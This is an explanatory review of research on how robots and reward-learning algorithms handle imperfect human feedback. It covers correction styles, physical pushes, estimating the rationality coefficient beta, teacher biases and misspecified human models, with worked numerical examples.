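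Laskey and colleagues had ten people teach a real robot to separate one object from a cluster, once by demonstrating and once by labelling. With data from 60 attempts, the robot succeeded 60% of the time with demonstrations and 40% with labels, a statistically significant difference. The researchers' analysis suggested that participants struggled to give labels after the fact.

Random slips are probably not the whole explanation. In a simulation on 100 small grid worlds, the same researchers replaced labels with random actions 30% of the time. With a flexible enough learning model and enough data, performance recovered equally well with labelling and demonstrating. So people either made more errors when labelling than when demonstrating, or made errors that don't average out, such as always steering too far.

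### Learning a person's correction style

If people make the same errors consistently, an algorithm might learn to undo them, which the noisily rational model can't do. In *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021) proposed MIND MELD, a method that estimates each person's habits.

In one study, 34 people sat at a steering wheel and watched 12 recorded drives in a simulator, in which a car headed for a large orange ball. People turned the wheel to show how the car should steer, but the car didn't respond. The researchers knew where the obstacles were, so a path-planning program could calculate the right steering angle at every moment. People's answers differed from the planner's mainly in size and timing. Some people turned the wheel too far and others not far enough, and some turned it too late and others too early.

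MIND MELD is a neural network that represents each person's style as a short list of numbers. It takes these numbers and a stretch of the person's steering, and predicts how far each steering label is from the right one. Suppose the right label is 20 degrees to the left at three seconds, and a person with slow, exaggerated reactions turns 30 degrees to the left at three and a half seconds. The network's input includes the labels before and after each moment, so it can learn to move this person's turns earlier and make them smaller.

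The network improved people's labels by 63%, measured against the planner's answers, on a calibration drive it had not trained on. The style numbers correlated strongly with both habits. But all 34 people had helped to train the network, the test used only one drive, and no car learned from the improved labels.

Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues filled these gaps in a larger study, *MIND MELD*, which trained the network on 76 people and then tested it on 42 others. Labels on the calibration drives improved by 55% for the original 76 people, but by only 37.6% for the new ones. The lower figure better indicates how much MIND MELD would help a new user.

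Each of the 42 people then taught three cars to drive a new route. One car copied demonstrations, one used DAgger with the raw labels, and one used DAgger with labels that MIND MELD had improved. The MIND MELD car reached the ball 2.1 times as often as the DAgger car and 2.6 times as often as the one that copied demonstrations. Its advantage over the DAgger car was larger for people who reacted later, as one would expect if MIND MELD was correcting their delay.

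People's labels were poor in both studies, but the car that learned from raw labels ended up slightly closer to the goal than the one that copied demonstrations, unlike the robot in Laskey and colleagues' pilot. Steering a car gives people fewer ways to make mistakes than controlling an arm.

MIND MELD needs a set of practice tasks with known right answers, which few designers have. The tasks must resemble the real one closely enough for a person's habits to carry over. In the driving simulator, a planner supplied the answers. But if a planner can solve tasks like the real one, the robot may not need a human teacher. The method is most useful when the answers are easy to calculate in a laboratory but unavailable where the robot will work.

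It also assumes that every task has one best solution. In the 2021 paper, Schrum and colleagues give the example of a passenger who prefers the scenic route to the fastest one. If the planner's answers all follow the fastest route, the network will remove this preference as if it were a bad habit. In a later version, *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023), the robot uses what it has learned about a person's style to coach them to give better demonstrations.

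### Pushes that change too much

People can also correct a robot by pushing it. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), ten people pushed a seven-joint arm as it carried a cup. Although their pushes were imperfect, people used less force and spent less time correcting the arm when it learned from the pushes and changed the rest of its path than when it gave way and then returned to its original plan.

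People's corrections are imperfect because it is hard to change only one aspect of a robot arm's motion. Someone who pushes the arm down to bring a cup closer to the table will probably also tilt the cup a little, and the robot can't determine which of these changes the person wanted.

Losey and colleagues describe the goal as a weighted sum of features, such as height above the table and the angle of the cup. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push and treats the result as the path the person wanted. The simplest rule for learning from this changes every weight at once:

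new weights = old weights + α × (features of the bent path − features of the original path).

Suppose the push increases closeness to the table by 0.3 and tilt by 0.1, with every feature on a scale from 0 to 1. If α is 1, the weight on closeness rises by 0.3 and the weight on tilt by 0.1. The robot then replans, and may carry the cup at a slant for the rest of the journey unless the person pushes again to correct the tilt, which they never meant to change.

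The proposed remedy is to change only the weight of the feature that moved most. In the example, the robot learns about closeness and ignores the tilt. The person can still correct another feature with the next push. But if they wanted to straighten the cup and moved it further down than they rotated it, the robot will learn only about closeness, which they didn't mean to correct.

The researchers simulated a person who wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards their own body. This person had to correct the arm during 5.2 time steps on average if it changed all the weights at once, and during 3.6 if it changed one at a time. The one-at-a-time rule could filter out the inward pull, a systematic error, because it was usually smaller than the intended change.

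Twelve people then tried both rules on the real arm. The researchers showed them the path the arm should take and explained how each rule worked. In one task, the arm carried the cup too high. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle.

| What people had to correct | Result of changing one weight at a time, compared with changing all |
|---|---|
| Height and angle | The arm learned both features better |
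| Height only | The arm kept the angle closer to the ideal, but learned the height less well |

People also felt they had less to undo. The arm changed its weights in the wrong direction less often, but this count favours the one-at-a-time rule, which makes fewer changes in total. How hard and how long people pushed did not differ significantly, and the paths the arm followed were about equally good overall.

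So the rule protects what the robot already does correctly but makes it somewhat worse at learning the rest. The loss in the height-only task may have come from pushes that rotated the cup more than they lowered it, since the arm learned nothing about height from them. Which rule is better depends on how often people mean to change several things with a single push, which the study didn't measure.

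### When the robot lacks the right concept

Both rules assume that the robot has a feature for whatever the person wants to change. If it doesn't, there is a model mismatch, and even a perfect push will teach the robot the wrong thing. Suppose the person rotates the cup to keep it upright, but the robot only tracks the cup's height. Rotating the cup also moves it slightly closer to the table, so the robot concludes that the person wants it lower.

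Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use the rationality coefficient β to detect such cases. They reason that if the person had wanted to change a feature the robot knows about, they would have done so efficiently. The robot therefore works out the smallest push that would have had the same effect on its known features, and compares it with the real one:

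β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)].

Here u is the person's push, u\* is the smallest equivalent push, k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ is the weight given to effort.

In a simple example, people can push only down or sideways, so k is 2, and λ is 1. One person pushes with a force of 3 downwards and 1 sideways, and another with 3 downwards and 4 sideways. If height is the only feature in the robot's model and sideways force doesn't affect it, a downward push of 3 would have been enough in both cases. The first person wasted little effort (10 − 9 = 1) and gets a β of 1. The second wasted much more (25 − 9 = 16) and gets a β of about 0.06, which suggests that most of that push was meant to correct something other than height.

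The robot then converts β into a probability that its known features explain the push, and scales down its learning to match, so a probability of 10% leads to roughly a tenth of the usual change. To do the conversion, Bobu and colleagues needed examples in which they knew what people were trying to correct. They asked 12 people to change a particular feature with one push, and calculated β with and without that feature in the robot's list. β was significantly higher when the feature was included.

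In the main experiment, 12 people corrected the arm in four tasks. The robot's model included the feature people were trying to correct in only two of them. When the feature was missing, the arm's behaviour had lower regret if the robot estimated β than if it used a fixed value (p = 0.001). When the feature was included, the two methods did about equally well. People also noticed less unintended learning when the robot estimated β, but they didn't think the robot understood them better or completed the task better. Ignoring a correction it can't interpret helps the robot avoid doing harm, but doesn't teach it to keep the cup upright.

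A low β can also have other causes. Someone who wants the cup lower but pushes clumsily will waste effort too, and the robot will discount a correction it could have used. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a person whose behaviour doesn't fit the noisily rational model. β usually describes the teacher, but here a low value may reflect the robot's list of features more than the teacher's behaviour.

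The same paper describes sensible demonstrations that looked careless. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm by hand while keeping the cup close to the table. Most lowered it gradually and smoothly. The robot's formula added up the distance to the table at every point on the path, so the best path by that measure went straight down and then along just above the surface. The smooth paths therefore looked like noisy attempts at the steep one. A single demonstration often wasn't enough to reveal the goal, but all 12 together were.

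More worryingly, a missing feature can produce a high β. In another test, people moved the cup from shelf to table while keeping it away from their bodies, a feature the robot lacked. Some of their paths also happened to stay well clear of a laptop, and distance from the laptop was a feature the robot had. From these paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that people wanted to protect the laptop. Its confidence was low for paths that kept away from the body but passed close to the laptop. The robot could detect that a feature was missing only if it had corrections from situations in which avoiding the person and avoiding the laptop required different paths.

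## What happens when the algorithm overrates its teacher

Most algorithms use a single fixed β, often 1, for every teacher and every kind of feedback. If β is too high, the algorithm treats the teacher's mistakes as strong evidence about the goal.

Suppose a teacher with β = 1 answers three comparisons, each between two options that differ by one unit of reward. The teacher gets each answer right 73% of the time, so at least two of the three answers are wrong 18% of the time. The robot has to choose between the true goal and its exact opposite, and starts with even odds.

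| Teacher's answers | How often this happens | Probability the robot gives the true goal if it assumes β = 1 | If it assumes β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three right | 39% | 95% | over 99.9999% |
| Two right, one wrong | 43% | 73% | 99.3% |
| One right, two wrong | 16% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Three wrong | 2% | 5% | under 0.0001% |

Both robots favour the goal that most of the answers support, but they differ in how sure they are. When the answers split two to one, the majority is right 73% of the time, but the robot that assumes β = 5 gives it a 99.3% chance of being right.

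That matters whenever the robot has anything else to take into account. If it had good reason to give the true goal a 90% probability beforehand, then after two wrong answers and one right one it would still give that goal 77% with β = 1, but only 6% with β = 5. An overconfident robot may also stop asking questions too early, or pass over a cautious action that would be acceptable under either goal.

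Assuming a β that is too low does less harm. At β = 0.2, the same three answers would lower the robot's confidence from 90% to 88%. But five correct answers in a row, starting from even odds, would raise it to only 73%, compared with 99.3% at β = 1.

### Measuring reliability with a known goal

Ghosal and colleagues propose to measure β instead of guessing it. In a calibration phase, they tell a person which reward function to pursue, collect feedback, and choose the β that makes this feedback most probable. For a single choice c from a set of options c′, that means maximising

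β r(c) − log Σ exp(β r(c′)),

and for several choices, the sum of these terms. The rewards are known, so they fix the scale that choices alone can't reveal.

If all the calibration pairs differ by one unit and the person gets 15 out of 20 right, the best fit is β = ln(15/5), or about 1.1. With 18 right, it is 2.2. With all 20 right, there is no finite best fit, because a higher β always fits better. But a person whose true β is 5 would get all 20 right 87% of the time. Calibrating on easy questions can therefore result in treating the teacher as optimal again, unless the designer caps the estimate or includes closer pairs.

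Ghosal and colleagues used 20 answers for each kind of feedback, five for each of four known reward functions, and report average errors in β of about 0.05 to 0.06. This is surprisingly accurate for comparisons, because by the usual statistical approximation even 20 ideally chosen pairs would leave a typical error of about a third of β. Either the average covers mostly teachers with a very low β, or the estimates used more than 20 answers. Demonstrations can give a more accurate estimate from the same number of answers, because each one contains many separate choices.

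### The case for guessing low

When calibration isn't possible, Ghosal and colleagues advise designers to underestimate the teacher's reliability rather than overestimate it. They support this with three propositions, only one of which holds up well. The version published at the AAAI conference in 2023 contains the same propositions and proofs.

Proposition 1 has a counterexample. The proposition is that if the person is optimal, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate at any β. If that held, no other reward function would make the person's answers more probable, so a low guess of β could never favour a wrong goal when the teacher is perfect. Suppose the true reward separates two options by 0.1, and a rival reward function separates them, in the same order, by 1. An optimal person picks the better option. At β = 1, the rival gives that answer a probability of 73% and the true reward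 only 52%, so the rival fits better.

The proof goes wrong because it leaves out the sum in the denominator of the choice rule, which changes with the reward function. It also relies on a false step: that if an option is best under the true reward, no other reward function gives that option a higher value.

The proposition still fails when all reward vectors must have the same length, as they do in Ghosal and colleagues' experiments. Suppose the true reward is 0.6 for a red tile and 0.8 for a blue one, and two paths differ only by one extra red tile. A vector that gives 1 for red and 0 for blue has the same length as the true one, and again assigns the right answer a higher probability (73% against 65%). These distortions would average out over many answers if the differences between the paths covered every direction evenly, but few real sets of questions meet that condition.

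An optimal answer still always has at least a chance-level probability under the true reward, so it never counts in favour of the exact opposite goal. This claim is weaker than the proposition, which does hold at β = 0, where all reward functions fit equally well, and in the limit of infinite β, where every reward function that ranks the chosen option first fits perfectly.

**Proposition 2 is that the robot becomes more confident as β increases.** The proof covers only β = 0 and the limit of infinite β, and confidence doesn't have to rise steadily in between. Suppose the robot starts with even odds on the same two reward functions, which have gaps of 1 and 0.1. One correct answer raises the probability of the wider-gap reward to 58% at β = 1 and 61% at β = 5. As β goes to infinity, that probability returns to 50%, because the correct answer becomes certain under both reward functions. The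 proposition does hold for a choice between a goal and its opposite, as in the three-answer example.

According to Proposition 3, if the person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as β increases. The proof correctly shows that this likelihood can't exceed exp(−βg), where g is the reward the person lost by choosing badly. For a mistake that loses one unit of reward, that limit is 37% at β = 1 and 0.7% at β = 5.

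Strictly, the limit on the likelihood falls exponentially as β increases, but the likelihood itself can rise first. Suppose a person can demonstrate any of twelve paths, one worth 3, one worth 2.9 and ten worth 0. The probability of demonstrating the 2.9 path is 8% at β = 0, 38% at β = 1 and 12% at β = 20. A high β therefore does the most damage when people make clear mistakes, and much less when they narrowly miss the best option.

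So the theory gives a good reason not to overrate a teacher who makes mistakes. It doesn't show that underrating a perfect teacher is harmless, which experiments would need to test.

### Simulated teachers

Ghosal and colleagues ran their experiments on a ten-by-ten grid of tiles in four colours, with a goal in the bottom right corner. The reward, which the robot did not know, gave each colour a value. After calibration, the robot received five pieces of feedback and worked out the best policy for its average estimate of the reward. The researchers then measured regret on a scale where 0 means the policy did as well as one based on the true reward and 1 means it did no better than moving at random.

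One robot assumed β = 1, another used the fitted value and a third knew the true value. When the simulated teachers were noisily rational but very unreliable, the robot that assumed β = 1 did much worse than the other two, which performed about equally well. When the teachers were more reliable than β = 1 implied, all three robots had similar regret. This was true of demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops.

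Underrating the teacher did increase the distance between the inferred tile values and the true ones, but the robot still acted well. Ghosal and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every reward can leave the best behaviour unchanged. A designer who wants to know what a tile is worth, or to reuse the values in a different task, has more reason to worry about underrating the teacher.

Other simulations suggest that the harm done by underrating the teacher depends on how much data there is. Choi and Kim, who gave their algorithm 240 demonstrations, found that a β of 1 did worse with very careful experts as well as with sloppy ones. Bajgar and colleagues trained their algorithm with four different values of β on one, seven or 15 simulated demonstrations. With few demonstrations, deliberately underestimating β worked best, but the true value became more important as the data grew. This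 makes sense if underestimating β mainly protects against a few unlucky mistakes, which matter less in a large dataset.

### Teachers with a bias

A fitted β can't describe someone whose errors all point the same way, but fitting it might still reduce the harm those errors do. Ghosal and colleagues tested this on simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, optimistic or swayed by the most intense moment of a path (extremal bias). In the strongest version of extremal bias, only the highest reward on the path counts. To simulate optimism, the researchers multiplied the probability of each outcome by exp(τ × its value) and rescaled. A demonstrator with τ = 2 treats a 50% chance of an outcome worth 1 rather than 0 as an 88% chance.

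Fitting β reduced regret for short-sighted and extremal teachers. When teachers were both moderately short-sighted and moderately extremal, average regret was 0.37 at β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted value and 0.05 for a robot that knew exactly how the teachers were biased. Fitting did not help with optimistic teachers, and regret grew as the bias became stronger.

The result depends partly on whether β carries over from the known goals to the unknown one. The best-fitting β was nearly the same across reward functions for a short-sighted teacher but varied more for an optimistic one, so a value fitted to four known goals could be wrong for the fifth. Strong optimism also produced behaviour that the noisily rational model couldn't reproduce with any reward function.

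With extremely short-sighted teachers, the robot did worse than one that knew about the bias, even though β carried over well and the model closely matched the teachers' behaviour. Almost every reward function fitted that behaviour about equally well, so the robot couldn't tell which one was right.

Fitting seems to have helped partly by lowering β. When the researchers replaced the default of 1 with 0.5 for short-sighted teachers, much of the gap between the default and the fitted value disappeared, and when they raised it to 5, the gap grew. A designer who can't calibrate β might get some of the same benefit by choosing a lower value.

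Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, applied a noisily rational model with β fixed at a high value, 10, to simulated teachers with various biases, and compared the results with those of a robot that knew the type of bias. Using the wrong model did far more harm than the biases themselves. In one example, a person who sees at most four steps ahead walks to a reward at the bottom of a grid because the one at the top is out of view. The robot concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one, because a nearly rational person would otherwise have gone up.

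The effect of a bias also depends on the kind of feedback. Optimism distorts a demonstration, because the person has to predict what each move will lead to, but it shouldn't affect a comparison of two finished paths. Short-sightedness can affect both. In the simulations with short-sighted teachers, fitting β clearly improved what the robot learned from comparisons, but the improvement with emergency stops was slight and not significant.

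### When a comparison is worth more than a demonstration

Demonstrations rule out more goals than comparisons do if the teacher is optimal. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons can rule out more when the teacher is unreliable, even if β is the same for both kinds of feedback.

A small example shows why. A robot arm is meant to press one of four buttons, each equally likely to be the right one. A demonstrator can go straight to one of the buttons or take one of ten wandering paths. Going straight to the right button is worth 1, and every other path is worth 0. In a comparison, the person chooses between the direct paths to two of the buttons. The table gives the average number of bits of information from one answer. Learning the right button for certain takes 2 bits.

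| Teacher's β | One demonstration | One comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 1 | 0.06 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 5 | 1.71 bits | 0.47 bits |

At β = 1, the demonstrator takes a wandering path 64% of the time, and the robot learns nothing from it. In the comparison, the person can't choose those paths. But the robot has to guess which two buttons to ask about, and half the time the right one isn't among them. This matters more at β = 5, where the demonstrator goes to the right button 92% of the time.

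Ghosal and colleagues' example has the same structure, with a few extreme options that reveal a lot about the goal and many conservative ones that reveal less. Adding conservative options makes demonstrations less informative, and adding possible goals does the same to comparisons. The β at which demonstrations become better than comparisons therefore depends on the task.

These figures are based on the number of answers and don't include the effort of giving them. Someone may be able to answer several comparisons in the time it takes to guide a robot arm through one path, and Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for time or mental effort.

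### Choosing the next question

A robot that can choose what to ask will usually pick the question with the highest expected information. It needs β to calculate this, so a wrong value can harm both its choice of question and its interpretation of the answer. In the four-button example, a robot that assumes β = 5 for a teacher with β = 1 will ask for a demonstration because it expects 1.71 bits of information. The answer contains only 0.06 bits on average, and the robot then gives it far too much weight.

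Ghosal and colleagues separated the two effects in simulations by giving the robot the correct β for choosing questions, for interpreting answers, for both or for neither.

| Simulated teacher | What the robot assumed by default | Where the correct β helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations 0.1, comparisons 10, stops 1 | 1 for everything | Choosing the question |
| Demonstrations 1, comparisons 0.5, stops 0.1 | 10 for everything | Interpreting the answer |
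| Comparisons the most reliable, but all three overrated | The same value for everything | Choosing the question, though interpretation mattered too |

In the first case, the robot's problem was knowing to ask for comparisons. Once it asked, it could interpret the answers without much harm, because the default was too low for comparisons. In the second case, demonstrations were the best choice and the robot would mostly have asked for them anyway, but it trusted them far too much.

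The advice to guess low therefore applies mainly to interpreting answers. A robot that underrates its best source of information may not use it. Ghosal and colleagues criticise the common practice of always starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons, because the better starting point depends on the teacher.

### Seven people on a grid

Ghosal and colleagues tested calibration with seven people, aged 21 to 58, on the same kind of grid. Each person gave 25 demonstrations and then 25 comparisons, five of each for each of five reward functions shown on the screen. To test one reward function, the researchers fitted β to the person's feedback on the other four.

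The researchers made the demonstrations difficult on purpose. The grid advanced six times a second, and if the person didn't press a key in time, the marker kept sliding in its last direction. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how many steps each path spent on each colour. The tile values were on the same screen, so anyone willing to do the arithmetic could work out the right answer.

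| What the robot learned from | Fitted β compared with β = 1 | p |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Better | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No significant difference | 0.34 |
| Both, with the robot choosing what to ask for | Better, by a larger margin | 0.0001 |

People were close to optimal at comparisons, so setting β to 1 probably underrated them, but this did no clear harm. That agrees with the simulations, although seven people are too few to rule out moderate harm.

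The p-values are probably too small, because the tests treat 35 trials as independent when they came from seven people. In the worst case, if each person's five trials all showed the same benefit, the p-value would rise to about 0.3 for demonstrations and about 0.1 for active choice. The true p-values lie between the reported values and these, and the evidence is stronger for active choice than for demonstrations.

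The study shows that calibration can help when one kind of feedback is much harder to give than another. The researchers designed the interface to make demonstrations less reliable than comparisons, so the study doesn't show that this is generally true. With an ordinary robot, comparisons might be less reliable, for instance if people can easily guide its arm by hand but have to compare videos in which depth is hard to judge.

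People also pursued assigned goals in both the calibration and the test, whereas in real use a robot would calibrate on an assigned goal and then learn one of the person's own. Someone might be slower and more careful with a goal they care about, or less consistent because they haven't fully decided what they want. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that getting people to adopt a calibration goal may be difficult, and they leave methods that don't need one to future work.

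### Estimating expertise without a known goal

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, propose a method of this kind, called IRLEED. It needs demonstrations from several people and a record of who gave which. It assumes that they share one true goal, but that each person i has a distorted version of it and a reliability of their own:

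reward as person i sees it = true reward + εᵢ, with rationality coefficient βᵢ.

The bias εᵢ describes systematic error and βᵢ random error, so unlike calibration, the method has a separate place for each. It estimates all of these together with the true reward, by repeating two steps:

1. Predict how each person would behave, given the current estimates.
2. Compare the prediction with what the person did, and adjust the estimates to reduce the difference. People with a higher βᵢ have more influence on the shared reward. If the predicted behaviour earns more than the person's real behaviour, judged by the reward as that person sees it, βᵢ goes down.

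The method can detect a bias only if people differ. Suppose three people guide a robot arm to a button, and one stops 2 cm short, one on target and one 2 cm past. A shared target at the button with small individual biases explains this well. If all three stop 3 cm past the button, a target at that point with no bias explains this perfectly, so the method will learn the wrong target.

Even when people differ, the data alone don't determine how to divide the reward between the shared part and the individual parts. A shared reward of zero with a complete private reward for each person would fit the data just as well. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore penalise large biases in the version they use for complex tasks. They don't guarantee that the method will find the true reward.

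Most of their experiments used simulated demonstrators. On a small grid, IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better on average than those of a standard method that assumes all demonstrations come from one expert. The researchers drew the biases at random around zero, which suits the method because such biases tend to cancel. In a simulated Moon landing with unreliable and biased demonstrators, IRLEED scored 1.34 times as much as the best demonstrator, while IQ, the method it builds on, scored 0.81 times as much.

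People came in only through existing recordings of skilled players of two Atari games. The researchers combined these with recordings of a trained program.

| Training data | Space Invaders: IQ | Space Invaders: IRLEED | Qbert: IQ | Qbert: IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program only | 754 | 768 | 8,092 | 8,049 |
| People only | 179 | 123 | 809 | 1,087 |
| Both | 755 | 910 | 8,182 | 9,336 |

The human recordings helped IRLEED but hardly helped IQ. This is weak evidence about human error, though, because the recordings came from screenshots of web browsers, with different colours and a different frame rate from the games the agents had to play. Beliaev and Pedarsani blame this mismatch for the poor results with human data alone. IRLEED may have learned to discount the human data more for the mismatch than for bad play. The test also treated the human data as a single source, so it didn't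 check whether the method can tell a good player from a poor one.

### A separate β for every answer

One person can also be more reliable on some questions than on others. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each comparison. They worked with written answers from language models, not robots. Another language model estimates the probability D that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the method sets

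β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.9 gets a β of 0.02, and one with D = 0.1 gets 0.98. Three suspect answers then count for much less than one trustworthy answer that contradicts them.

The researchers in this experiment assigned the preference labels themselves instead of collecting them from people. They took multiple-choice questions designed to provoke biases such as the gambler's fallacy and, by default, labelled the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. Models trained with the adjusted β chose biased answers significantly less often than models trained without it.

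This works only if the judge can recognise a bias. For the larger of the two datasets, the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the cases where the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its verdicts in those cases. A robot would need a judge that can tell from a person's push or rating whether they had misjudged the distance, which is harder than spotting a well-known fallacy in a text. Because β can't go below zero, the method can ignore a wrong answer but can't learn the opposite from it.

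### Adding noise to six kinds of feedback

Ghosal and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz and colleagues compared six: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a score for a group of similar situations and actions) and preferences between two descriptions. They used ten simulated tasks, including walking robots and highway driving, and generated 10,000 examples of each kind from programmed rewards and trained agents.

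With error-free feedback, descriptions and preferences between descriptions generally gave the best results, though demonstrations were best for a swimming robot. As the researchers added more noise, the rewards that two walking robots learned from ratings and comparisons moved away from the true reward fastest, while those learned from descriptions were more stable. Rewards learned from demonstrations were also less affected, but they had matched the true reward less closely to begin with.

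At first sight this conflicts with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that demonstrations lose the most value when the teacher is unreliable. But the two studies simulate different kinds of unreliability. Ghosal and colleagues' demonstrator chooses worse actions, and each mistake changes the rest of the path. Metz and colleagues start with a recording of an expert and add random numbers to the recorded positions and actions, which is more like a faulty sensor than a careless person. Their algorithm then learns that the demonstration is better than random behaviour, which is still true of a blurred recording of an expert. (Their noise formulas also use β for the amount of noise, so a high β there means a worse teacher.)

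The ranking of the six kinds of feedback also depends on how noise levels are matched across them. A noise level of 0.2 means a standard deviation of two points on a ten-point rating, or random error equal to a fifth of the usual variation in a robot's joints, but nobody has shown that the same person would make errors of both sizes.

Moderate noise sometimes led to better agents, especially with corrections, even though it made the learned reward less accurate. More generally, a closer match to the true reward didn't reliably produce a better agent. A humanoid robot walked almost as well as the expert with a learned reward that matched the true one poorly, while a four-legged robot did badly with one that matched it well. This is a reason to judge β by the robot's regret as well as by the accuracy of the inferred reward.

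Averaging the rewards learned from all six kinds of feedback matched the best single kind for one walking robot, but did no better than the average single kind for another. Metz and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the reward models whose predictions were less uncertain. But a model trained on consistently wrong answers can still make predictions with very low uncertainty, so this weighting can favor an unreliable teacher.

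Newer work on combining feedback still relies on simulated teachers. *MAVRL* (2026), for example, generates its comparisons with β = 5 in every task. Kharyal and colleagues compared simulated ratings with ratings from eight people, and their agents did slightly better with the simulated ones. However, their method doesn't need a β, so designers can't use the result to choose a value for people.

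## Whether more feedback cancels the errors

Calibrating a teacher takes effort, and a designer might hope to avoid it by collecting so much feedback that the mistakes cancel out. That works if four things are true:

1. Errors are independent, so one wrong answer doesn't make another more likely.
2. Each answer is more likely to be right than wrong.
3. Everyone who gives feedback has the same goal in mind.
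4. The algorithm's model of error is about right.

Suppose a robot asks the same question several times and takes the majority answer. The table shows how often that answer would be wrong for three kinds of teacher.

| Teacher | 5 answers | 25 answers | 101 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips on 14% of answers, independently | 2.2% | under 0.001% | almost never |
| Misjudges 14% of questions, the same way every time | 14% | 14% | 14% |
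| Contradicts the intended goal in 55% of answers, independently | 59% | 69% | 84% |

The first row uses the rough slip rate from Yu and colleagues' repeated good/bad ratings. The last row uses the lower of the two rates at which people contradicted the hand-written reward for the pen-turning hand. Results in the last row get worse with more answers because the answers show the labellers' preferences more clearly, and those preferences differ from what the reward measures.

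All four premises can fail with real people. Independence fails when someone's standards drift during a session, as they did for many of Yu and colleagues' workers. The second premise holds for slips measured against a person's own opinion, but not for the pen comparisons measured against the reward. The third fails when people apply different criteria, as when some participants praised a virtual dog only for correct steps and others praised any step along the path. The fourth fails to describe the eight people in the Q-OIL study, who took over after poor recent progress rather than in response to the robot's current action, as the usual model assumes.

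Even a modest correlation between errors limits how much collecting more ratings can help. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then n ratings average out error only as well as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, 100 ratings are equivalent to 4.8 independent ratings, and adding more cannot raise that figure above five.

### When the model of the teacher is slightly wrong

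No model of a person is exactly right, so a designer needs to know how much a small error in the model affects the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) compares the error in the human model with the error in the inferred reward. The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's policy and the policy the algorithm assumes, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ. The second is the squared distance between the inferred reward parameters and the true ones.

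The first result applies to continuous actions. For any assumed model of a person and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person who is almost identical to the model but whose goal the algorithm infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

In their example, a person picks a position between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines which end is better. The algorithm assumes the person is noisily rational, so when it sees a single choice at the top end, it infers that θ is about 1. The real person follows the same rule unless θ is below 0.001, in which case they are a billion times as likely to pick from a tiny sliver around the chosen position. Their choice is therefore strong evidence that θ is near 0.

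If the sliver is a trillionth of the range wide, even this person would pick from it only about six times in 10,000, so the two models are nearly indistinguishable. The example is also very contrived, because the bias has to sit exactly where the data are. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this and think such cases are unlikely in practice.

Their second result gives a condition under which the damage stays proportionate. Plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameter. The curve must be an arch with at least some minimum curvature c, a property called strong log-concavity. Then, on average,

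‖inferred θ − true θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × divergence.

Roughly, once an action starts to become less appealing as the parameter rises, it must not become more appealing again. Many ordinary models meet this condition, but Hong and colleagues found an exception, a three-by-three grid where going up is the best move when a reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, and not when it is between 4 and 6.

They require the condition for both the person and the algorithm's model. Their proof has a gap because it drops a term as if it were a divergence, which can't be negative, but this term can be. A shorter argument gives the same limit for large amounts of data. The true parameter can't fit the data worse than the inferred one by more than the divergence, and the curvature of the algorithm's model converts that difference in fit into a distance between the two parameters. This argument needs the condition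 only for the algorithm's model, where a designer can check it.

Suppose two options differ in reward by θ, the true value of θ is 1, and the algorithm assumes that β = 1 and that θ is between −2 and 2. The real person follows the same rule but answers at random 10% of the time, so they pick the better option in 70.8% of cases rather than the 73.1% the model predicts. The algorithm infers that θ is 0.89. The formula's upper bound on the error is 0.16, and the actual error is 0.11.

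So a small mistake in the model does only a little harm here, but more feedback won't correct it. As answers accumulate, the estimate settles at 0.89 and the robot becomes more certain of it. After 10,000 typical answers, it would favour 0.89 over the true value by about 600,000 to 1.

Hong and colleagues also derive limits for particular biases, but these can be too loose to use. Suppose there are four actions, no reward is larger than 1, and a person discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.8 per step while the algorithm assumes 0.9. The limit on the divergence is then 40, although the divergence in such a problem could never exceed about 21.

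Their experiments were more encouraging. In three grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip off course or cared too little about later rewards. In a Moon-landing game, they misjudged the engines' power or were still learning to play. Small gaps between the real and assumed policies consistently went with small errors in the inferred reward.

For a test with human data, the researchers collected landings from ten people and trained a program to imitate them. People often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers treated the program as the true human policy. They started the algorithm's model as a near-optimal player and moved it towards the program in steps. The error in the reward fell as the model got closer to the program.

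This test was fairly easy because the reward had one unknown number, the position of the landing pad, and every step mixed more of the correct policy into the model. A real designer has no correct policy to mix in, and might improve a model in one respect while making it worse in another. The test also combined ten people into one policy, so it doesn't show how well a shared model would work for each of them.

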